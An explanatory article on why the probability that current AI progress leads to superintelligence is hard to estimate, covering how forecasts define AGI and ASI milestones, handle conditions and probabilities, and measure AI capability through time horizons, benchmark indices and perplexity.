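# Why the probability that current AI progress leads to superintelligence is hard to estimate

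## What is being estimated

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability across virtually all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. Forecasters disagree about whether current AI progress will produce one, and their estimates of when differ by decades. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert on the institute's panel that spring gave a similar-sounding milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

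As of December 2026, AI already outperforms people at much intellectual work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists examples, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time under an outside force, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published new results on skills that matter for AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these skills are getting harder to measure. Models do worse at work that depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that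 when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is uncertain whether AI's strength will extend to the rest of cognitive work, and how far past human level it will then go.

The gap between "before 2028" and "2050" is partly real disagreement and partly a result of the two groups forecasting different events under different conditions.

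### The parts of a forecast

A checkable forecast has an event, a date, a set of conditions and a probability. Many forecasters replace the single date with a probability distribution over years.

Public predictions often lack some of these. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives that prediction about a 6% chance, but it first had to define the phrase precisely enough for the prediction to be judged true or false. A looser definition would have produced a higher probability, even with no difference in actual AI progress.

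The probability that current AI progress leads to superintelligence is a degree of belief. It can't be measured as a frequency, because nobody can rerun history and count the outcomes. A forecaster who gives 30% would think $30 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Two people can look at the same evidence and give different probabilities without either making a mistake in arithmetic. But each person's probabilities for the event happening and not happening must add up to 100%, and an event can't be more likely than another event it requires. For example, someone who gives 40% to AI that beats every expert by 2040 must give at least 40% to AI that beats the average worker by then.

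A conditional probability is the chance of one thing supposing that another is true. To get the chance that both happen, multiply:

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A, given B)

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, called LEAP, offers a real case. The organisers asked for the chance that a majority of panelists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Then they asked, supposing this happens, in which year. The median expert, meaning the middle answer when all the answers stand in order, gave 80% to the first question. For the second, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 80% gives plain, unconditional chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%. ("About", because each figure is a median over many people, and the middle person on one question need not be the middle person on the next.)

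Those three products are points on a cumulative distribution, the curve that gives the chance that the event has happened by each year. The chance that it happens between two years is the difference between the curve's values at those years, which is 20% for 2050 to 2065. The curve never falls, but it can level off below 100%. Here it is at 80% in 2100, and the remaining 20% is the chance that the event happens later or never.

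The median year is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. That year is 2050 only if we assume that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the curve is at 40% in 2050 and reaches 50% around 2057, if we draw a straight line between the known points. The headline "Experts expect AGI in 2050" therefore leaves out an assumption that moves the median about seven years earlier. A forecaster who thinks AGI will probably never arrive has no median year.

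A median year doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a distribution for when a milestone they call the Automated Coder would arrive, meaning AI good enough that the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, but Halstead was 90% confident that the milestone would arrive by January 2050, while Lifland reached the same confidence only in October 2070. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that when growth may be exponential or faster, the margins of error widen so quickly that a mean or median may be of little use for decisions.

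Survey estimates also depend on how researchers fit a curve to a few answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who publish at leading AI venues, in the third round of a series called ESPAI. For each milestone, they collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent and fitted a gamma distribution to them. A gamma curve always climbs to 100%, so even a respondent who thinks there is a one in five chance that machines never reach the milestone gets a fitted curve on which they eventually do. This hardly affects estimates for the next few decades, but it matters to anyone using the survey to estimate whether a milestone will ever be reached, rather than when.

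### Several events under one name

AGI usually means AI about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, but sources differ on which person. Genewein and colleagues use roughly the median human. The LEAP panel uses a professional at the 90th percentile of every mainly non-physical occupation. In the charts of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, "AGI" means AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A date estimated under one of these definitions therefore doesn't apply to the others.

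Longer names can be ambiguous too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight families of definition. One is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), described there as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a wording taken from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Grace and colleagues use the same name for machines that beat human workers at every task, which is a much stricter definition. The RAND review at one point attaches the looser definition to the results for the stricter one.

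The table lists the thresholds used in the most quoted forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the simulation behind the project's forecasts, gives the exact tests for the project's milestones.

| Bar | Who uses it | What the AI must be able to do | Fine print |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Grace and colleagues | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Feasibility counts, adoption does not |
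| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | It is enough that such machines could exist |
| AGI, as LEAP defines it | Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | Human performance as of 2025; commercially available; running cost at most five times that of human labour |
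| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI Futures Project | All of AI research and development, with a sense for promising experiments equal to the top human researcher's | Must manage on a small share of the company's computing power |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Test: with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
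| ASI, narrower gap | AI Futures Project | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional | Same test, at this higher level of quality |
| ASI, wider gap | Genewein and colleagues | Outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, in virtually every field, at least ten times faster | The experts have the technology of 2010 |

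Only the last two rows describe superintelligence as defined in the opening paragraph. The others describe AI at or somewhat above human level, though journalists and forecasters often discuss them as if they were superintelligence.

An AI can meet one of the table's definitions without having met all the less advanced ones. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones if read literally, so an AI that can do any desk job but cannot wire a new house would count as TED-AI but not as HLMI. (Grace and colleagues' respondents placed wiring a house among the later tasks AI would be able to do, 17 years out.) The definitions also differ on cost. A system that does all office work at three times a worker's wage satisfies LEAP's cost rule but fails HLMI, which has to be cheaper than people. The Superhuman AI Researcher is narrower than the definitions next to it because it covers only one occupation.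 Lifland and colleagues describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team with no AI. They track AI research because an AI that excels at it could help build everything further down the table.

The phrase "twice the gap" needs unpacking, since the AI Futures Project gives it a mathematical meaning. Its authors start from the spread of human ability in some line of work and measure each person's distance from the median in standard deviations. For an AI beyond any living person they imagine drawing endlessly many more people from the same source, as if from parallel Earths, and ask how rare a person of that ability would be. That rarity converts back into standard deviations. The bar is then

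s(AI) − s(best) = 2 × (s(best) − s(median))

Suppose the best human is three standard deviations above the median, about one person in 740. The AI must be six standard deviations higher, at nine, which on a normal curve is about one person in nine billion billion. The formula is exact, but nobody can check it by experiment, and the answer depends entirely on the shape of the curve far beyond the range of any human so far. The group first used this construction for a superintelligent AI researcher, another milestone in its model, and then applied it to ASI.

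Genewein and colleagues' characterisation also can't be tested in practice, because no one will assemble tens of thousands of experts, take away every tool invented since 2010 and wait a decade. They acknowledge that it is informal. They treat machine intelligence as a continuum, using a theoretical measure called the Legg-Hutter score, and argue that for their purposes a large difference between AGI and ASI matters more than a sharp line between them.

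The LEAP organisers instead define the event as more than half of their panelists agreeing that AGI exists, so a vote settles the question. This makes the forecast one about opinion. Panelists might recognise AGI late, or get carried away and declare it too early, so even a forecaster who understood the technology perfectly would still have to guess how the panel would vote.

### Bars that move

Every threshold in the table compares AI with people, and people keep getting better tools. For example, an accountant might close ten sets of books a week alone and thirty with an AI assistant. Whether a new system that closes twenty on its own has "outperformed a human" depends on whether the accountant may use the assistant.

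Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which the comparison allows people any technology they can build. People could then meet any challenge by first inventing ASI and giving it the task, so no machine could ever count as superhuman. To avoid this, Genewein and colleagues limit the experts in their definition to 2010 technology and a ten-year deadline, which they judge too little to build ASI first.

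Other forecasters set the human baseline in different ways. LEAP uses human performance as of 2025. The AI Futures Project imagines placing the AI in the world as it is at the time of writing, and for the Superhuman AI Researcher it assumes a human team without AI. The HLMI question in the ESPAI survey sets no such baseline. It compares "unaided machines" with human workers and leaves open which tools the workers have. A respondent who pictures office workers in 2045, each with a very good AI, faces a much harder bar than one who pictures office workers in 2023, and should give a later date, but the published results combine both kinds of answer.

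Genewein and colleagues also considered a deliberately moving threshold, "human obsolescence", under which AI counts as superintelligent once it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They rejected it, partly because it is higher than their own threshold, perhaps much higher if people can keep adding something useful to very strong AI. They also thought it would mislead, because even if people could add no cognitive work, someone would still have to want the results and put them to use.

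### Three readings of one question

Fixing the event does not yet fix the question. "Will current AI progress lead to superintelligence?" can mean at least three things.

The claim that current AI progress leads to superintelligence can mean that companies will reach it by using today's methods with more computing power and data. It can also mean that today's research effort will produce superintelligence, with whatever new methods the field finds along the way. Or it can mean only that superintelligence will arrive by some date, say the end of 2040, however it comes about.

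An imaginary forecaster might answer 15% to the first, 80% to the second and 40% to the third, and be perfectly consistent. Her beliefs could look like this:

| | By the end of 2040 | After 2040 | At any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's methods, scaled up | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| New methods from today's research effort | 28% | 37% | 65% |
| Either | 40% | 40% | 80% |

The remaining 20% covers the cases where today's effort never produces superintelligence, perhaps because it runs out of money or ideas, or because superintelligence turns out to be impossible in practice. For simplicity, she gives unrelated efforts no chance of succeeding by 2040. The table also gives her conditional probabilities. If scaling is going to work, she thinks there is an 80% chance (12 out of 15) that it will work by 2040. If the field needs new methods and finds them, the chance of superintelligence by 2040 is about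 43% (28 out of 65).

A newspaper could call this person a sceptic or an enthusiast, depending on which cell it printed. The readings are easy to mix up because arguments about AI tend to concern the first, while published estimates are nearly always of the third. Someone who argues that language models lack a way to keep learning after training is disputing the 15%, but the 80% may still hold if researchers are likely to develop one.

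The line between the first two readings is also blurry. Genewein and colleagues separate scaling from three other routes to ASI (new paradigms, large collectives of AI agents, and self-improvement), but say that several may run at once. They also note that past efficiency gains came largely from many small changes, and less from breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It is unclear how many small changes make a new method. And if a scaled-up version of today's AI discovered a new method, one forecaster would count that as scaling and another as new ideas. The first reading therefore seems to have no precise answer until someone says what they would count as "today's methods".

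### Conditions

Forecasters usually set some possibilities aside before they give a number. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume, for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They gave no such instruction for full automation of labor (FAOL) in the same survey. The two events sound almost identical, but the dates for FAOL were some seventy years later. The difference in instructions is one of several possible reasons, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

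Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The assumption came out of a correction in August, when the AI Futures Project's forecasters acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had never been clear whether their dates were for the actual world or for one in which nobody deliberately slows AI development. Their supplementary materials implied the first, while some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed the second. They decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, because they considered this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

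That is a defensible choice, but it changes how to read the number. Getting back to the actual world takes one more step. Write E for the event and S for a slowdown:

P(E) = P(E, given no S) × P(no S) + P(E, given S) × P(S)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 without a slowdown, a 10% chance with one, and a 40% chance of a slowdown. The overall chance is 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 34%. Including the chance of a slowdown lowers the estimate by sixteen points, and that chance is a judgement about politics, not AI research. Lifland and colleagues have a particular reason to keep the chance of a slowdown out of their forecast. They use the forecast, which assumes no slowdown, to argue for an industry-wide pause, and such a pause would make that assumption false.

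Conditions that sound alike can also exclude different things. Sarma and colleagues mostly assume that present trends in investment and scaling will persist, but they list five possible causes of another "AI winter", a long lull in research: a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tight credit, public backlash, and regulation. A condition of "no deliberate slowdown" excludes backlash and regulation but not the other three. "As fast as is technically feasible" arguably excludes tight credit too. It is unclear whether any of the five would count as a "major negative disruption" to science, so each ESPAI respondent had to decide individually.

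The LEAP question, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports it, has no such condition, so its panelists had to allow for wars, bans and market crashes. Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 could therefore come from the difference between a world where nothing slows progress and the world people expect.

### Existing, being in use, changing society

An AI system can reach a given level of capability inside a laboratory long before anyone outside notices. Sarma and colleagues divide the path into three stages. In the first, a system with the capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it. In the second, the capability is part of widely used products and workflows. In the third, the capability measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

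The gaps between the stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the sector first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and Sarma and colleagues point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. They add that very capable AI might speed up its own deployment, so past gaps are a poor guide to future ones. Still, a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right, because the first means stage one and the second means stage three.

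Each threshold in the table falls somewhere on this path. The AI Futures Project's milestones are reached when a system exists. LEAP's AGI must be commercially available, so a model that its maker keeps private doesn't count, and the panel must then agree that it qualifies. That puts the event somewhere between the first stage and the second. In the same round, LEAP's organisers separately asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, which is a question about the third stage.

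HLMI and FAOL are stage-one events by definition, because both definitions include the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". But Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents took FAOL to require actual adoption. The RAND review also mistakenly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If careful reviewers misread the question this way, a fair number of busy survey respondents probably did too, in which case the very late dates for FAOL partly reflect how slowly respondents expect employers to change.

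Putting two forecasts into the same terms reduces the difference between them but does not eliminate it. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The August forecasts for the Automated Coder come close to a controlled test of this. Lifland and colleagues used the same definition, condition and model, and each entered his own estimates. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that the milestone would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland's date for the same confidence was forty years later. They disagreed about how to interpret the evidence on AI progress, starting with how fast AI is improving and what scale to measure it on.

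## Measuring how far AI has come

To judge how far AI is from superintelligence, a forecaster needs a scale with four properties. People would agree on what it covers. Equal steps on it would represent equal gains in ability, since otherwise "AI improved twice as fast this year" has no clear meaning. It would extend well above human level, where superintelligence lies. And someone would know the value at which superintelligence begins.

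No existing measure has all four properties, and none has the last. The table compares six measures on the other three. (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.)

| Measure | What the number is | Agreed content | Equal steps | Room above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg-Hutter score | Weighted reward across all computable environments | Nearly, but one arbitrary choice can change any score | Of reward, not clearly of ability | Yes |
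| Benchmark score | Share of questions answered correctly | Only within its subject | No | Stops at 100% |
| Time horizon | Length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time | Mostly software | Of human time, not clearly of ability | Yes, if people can time such long tasks |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | One score fitted to results on many benchmarks | Changes with the benchmarks | By assumption | Yes, while people keep writing harder benchmarks |
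| Ten-ability score | Share of human cognitive abilities that an AI has | Broad, from tests designed for people | No | Stops at 100%, which is human level |
| Perplexity | How badly a model predicts unseen text | Depends on the text | Of prediction, not clearly of ability | Yes |

### An exact definition that nobody can compute

The Legg-Hutter score is the theoretical measure behind the continuum of machine intelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among that paper's authors, published it in 2007. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the definition into a sum with one term for every environment μ:

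Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbol π stands for the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has seen so far. An environment, μ, is any world that a computer program could simulate and that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score across all environments, with the simplest weighted most heavily. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth.

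Nobody can calculate this number for a real system. To find the shortest program for an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those run forever, and there is no general method for determining which ones will eventually stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

Even with unlimited computing power, an agent's score would depend on the choice of programming language, because the definition relies on program length but doesn't specify a language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that any computable agent, however simple, scores near the top of the scale under some programming language and near the bottom under another. The definition still gives a precise sense in which a machine could be far more intelligent than a person, but it can't be used to measure how close today's AI is to that.

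### Time horizons

A time horizon is much easier to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how. METR first estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert. It then has an AI model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on why AI ability is so hard to measure, gives the curve in a form equivalent to this one:

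P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^α)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and α controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is 1 / (1 + 1), so the chance of success is 50% whatever the value of α.

Suppose α is 1 and a model has a horizon of 16 hours. Its chance of success is 94% on a one-hour task, 80% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 64-hour task. So the model still fails one four-hour task in five, and it can't be relied on to finish two days of work. The 16 hours refer to how long a task takes a human, and the AI may need only minutes.

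By early 2026, the newest models could already do most of METR's test tasks, and METR was running out of hard ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the others would take.

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published results on a new task set that includes much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. On the tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

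The models did worse where the work needed judgement, as in the evaluation-design test described earlier, though they were improving there too. This is probably because, as Newsroom America explains, much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. That works well when a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The 27-hour figure therefore applies to the kind of work where current training is most effective, and the horizon for an average desk job could be much shorter.

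The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the human times treated as rough estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less certain. If METR's times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, and a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the present rate of doubling, that factor amounts to only about four months of progress. A more serious possibility, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test, is that METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, in which case the doubling time itself could be wrong.

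The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR enlarged its earlier set from 170 tasks to 228, the measured doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the measured trend changed slightly because the new tasks were spread a little differently in difficulty.

### Joining benchmarks together

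Most AI models have taken only a minority of the available benchmarks, and an old model and a new one may have none in common. The research group Epoch AI gets round this with its Capabilities Index, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. As Lewis explains, it assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

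C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of all three that best reproduce the known scores.

For example, suppose two benchmarks both have an α of 1. An old model scores 27% on the easier benchmark, which puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty. A second model scores 88%, two units above, so it is three units ahead of the old model. On the harder benchmark, the second model scores 27% and a third scores 88%. The third model is three units ahead of the second and so six ahead of the old one, although the old and third models were never tested on the same benchmark.

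The numbers on the published scale are set by convention. GPT-5 scores 150 on the current version but scored 2.7 on the first. As with degrees Celsius, the zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 165 isn't 10% more capable than GPT-5.

The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the scores down by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone. An index with more software benchmarks could have put Fable first overall.

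This makes changes in the trend hard to interpret. The index began to rise faster in 2024, at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to other areas. Lewis suggests that some of the acceleration may not be real, because benchmark writers turned to multi-step reasoning in the same period, which may have tilted the index towards the new models' strengths. In Lewis's analysis, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. That fits the explanation but, as Lewis says, is far from conclusive, because the benchmarks could have become sharper while AI progress really did speed up. METR's time horizons also show an acceleration in 2024,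 but METR's longer tasks may separate models more sharply than its short ones, so the agreement between the two measures may come from a shared flaw.

### A test designed for people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) scores AI on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of how human mental abilities divide up. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total. The ten include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory and the ability to store new long-term memories. An AI that matches a well-educated adult on all of them scores 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

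Of the measures in the table that people can compute, this one has the strongest claim to content that people agree on, since psychologists developed the list over decades without AI in mind. It also exposes gaps, such as GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories. The score can show an AI approaching human level, but not how far past it the AI has gone. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so an AI that proves famous open theorems would get the same ten points out of ten.

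### Predicting text

Companies build language models by first training them to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score the result. Take a text the model has not seen, and look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Then average the negative logarithms:

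loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token)

This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss would be 1.39 and its perplexity 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure of AI progress. A lower loss means that a model predicts text better. He argued that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict text, and that the other techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. He also published the losses of OpenAI's own models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the data cover 13 models, all tested on the same unseen sample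 of OpenAI's code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan released Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan also argued that companies could easily game a limit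 on loss, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

Gaming is mainly a concern once a limit exists, but the omission of reinforcement learning already matters to forecasters, and there is good evidence for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. METR's measurements cover part of that period and show the time horizon rising from about four minutes for GPT-4 to over three and a half hours for GPT-5. A forecaster who watched only perplexity would have missed almost all of this increase.

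Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, that had the same perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Newer models still scored higher on the Capabilities Index. Their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%), so roughly half of the progress came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies' private models.

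Comparisons between companies are even harder. Models split text into tokens differently, which changes the average, and each company tests on different text. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

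Perplexity has the advantages that it isn't limited by human ability and needs no human graders. Kaplan agrees that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Raschka notes how well it still tracks models' perceived real-world performance. But a model can predict text better than people do without being superintelligent. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger, Chan and colleagues, 2022) found that people did worse at the task than even a small version of GPT-3.

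### Unequal steps

The best case against reading any of these charts literally is Lewis's argument about equal steps. Someone who gets six questions right on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, though not necessarily 50% better. The scores support a ranking, but the size of the gap depends on which questions were on the test.

Equal increases in a model's time horizon aren't necessarily equal gains in ability, even though time is measured in fixed units. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If every added minute were the same gain in ability, that single update would be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

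It seems more natural to count doublings. On that scale, the update amounted to about 1.3 doublings, and the exponential curve becomes a straight line. Lewis also found that each doubling corresponds to about six more percentage points of METR's tasks solved. The exponential curve and the straight line therefore show much the same data on different vertical scales.

Lewis suggests that the exponential trend in task length may come from people, because the time someone needs for a task grows exponentially as it gets harder for them. A mathematics student might answer in an hour a question that would take most people weeks of study, but we wouldn't usually call the student hundreds of times as able. A task's length also depends on who does it. METR's engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers at tasks taken from METR's own code.

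Equal steps on the Capabilities Index represent equal gains in capability only by assumption. Because of the choice of σ, the formula treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. Epoch AI's researchers also tried a function made of straight lines, which fitted the data equally well. An early version of the index put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many people had been more impressed by the earlier jump, and the data cannot settle which was larger.

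The objection has limits. To predict when a time horizon will reach one month, a forecaster needs a regular trend and a known target, but doesn't need each doubling to be an equal gain in "true" ability. Equal steps matter for claims that AI is halfway to superintelligence, or that its progress is speeding up or slowing down. Lewis also leaves open the possibility of a better scale. Early thermometers also gave conflicting readings, and physicists developed a proper temperature scale by improving theory and instruments together.

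### Benchmarks that wear out

A benchmark is most informative while models get some of it right and some of it wrong, and that period can be short. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, fourteen months later. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished strong models from one another.

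The case is extreme, but it is not the only one. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Some also leak into training data, so a model may have learned the answers before the test.

When a benchmark is saturated, scores level off near 100%, which can look like a slowdown in AI. The ceiling can also hide a large difference between models, since two that both score 98% might perform very differently on harder tasks.

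Replacing tests that have become too easy takes more work as AI improves. Timing two specialists on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. Testing AI above human level also requires someone or something that can recognise a good answer. A computer can check a formal proof that no person could have found, so tests in mathematics and programming can extend well past human ability. Nobody has an equivalent check for a legal strategy or a research plan, and a human grader might mark a superhuman plan down for being strange. The tests that can measure furthest beyond human ability therefore cover the kinds of work at which AI is already strongest.

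### Level on one scale, far apart on another

If ability were a single quantity and the measures were good, models that tie on one measure should roughly tie on the others. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) provides a test of this. Epoch AI gave AI models its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

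*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on their successors, which were roughly level at the top of the Capabilities Index. On tasks from Epoch AI's work, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Benchmarks with fixed answers hardly test for these weaknesses.

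*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, while finding it weak at software engineering. Both groups of researchers set out to measure valuable professional work, but they chose different work and ranked different models first, so Fable's first place does not show that it is the better worker in general.

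In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found another gap, between benchmark-based time horizons and the figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted the benchmark horizons from Capabilities Index scores, so the conversion may explain some of the gap. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, far too much to attribute to noise in METR's human times.

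These results support the common objection that intelligence isn't one quantity and so can't be measured on one scale. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the newest models "Jagged AGI" because they match human experts at many tasks done on a computer and fall well behind at others. The models look jagged partly because they are compared with people. Lewis illustrates this with an imagined bat scientist, who finds humans astonishingly good at vision and terrible at sonar.

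A broad average such as the Capabilities Index can be informative even if it combines different abilities. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why IQ predicts school grades and job performance fairly well. Similarly, AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The index also correlates well with the logarithm of METR's time horizons. A model that scores 15 points higher than another is very likely to be better at most things, although a gap of one or two points means little.

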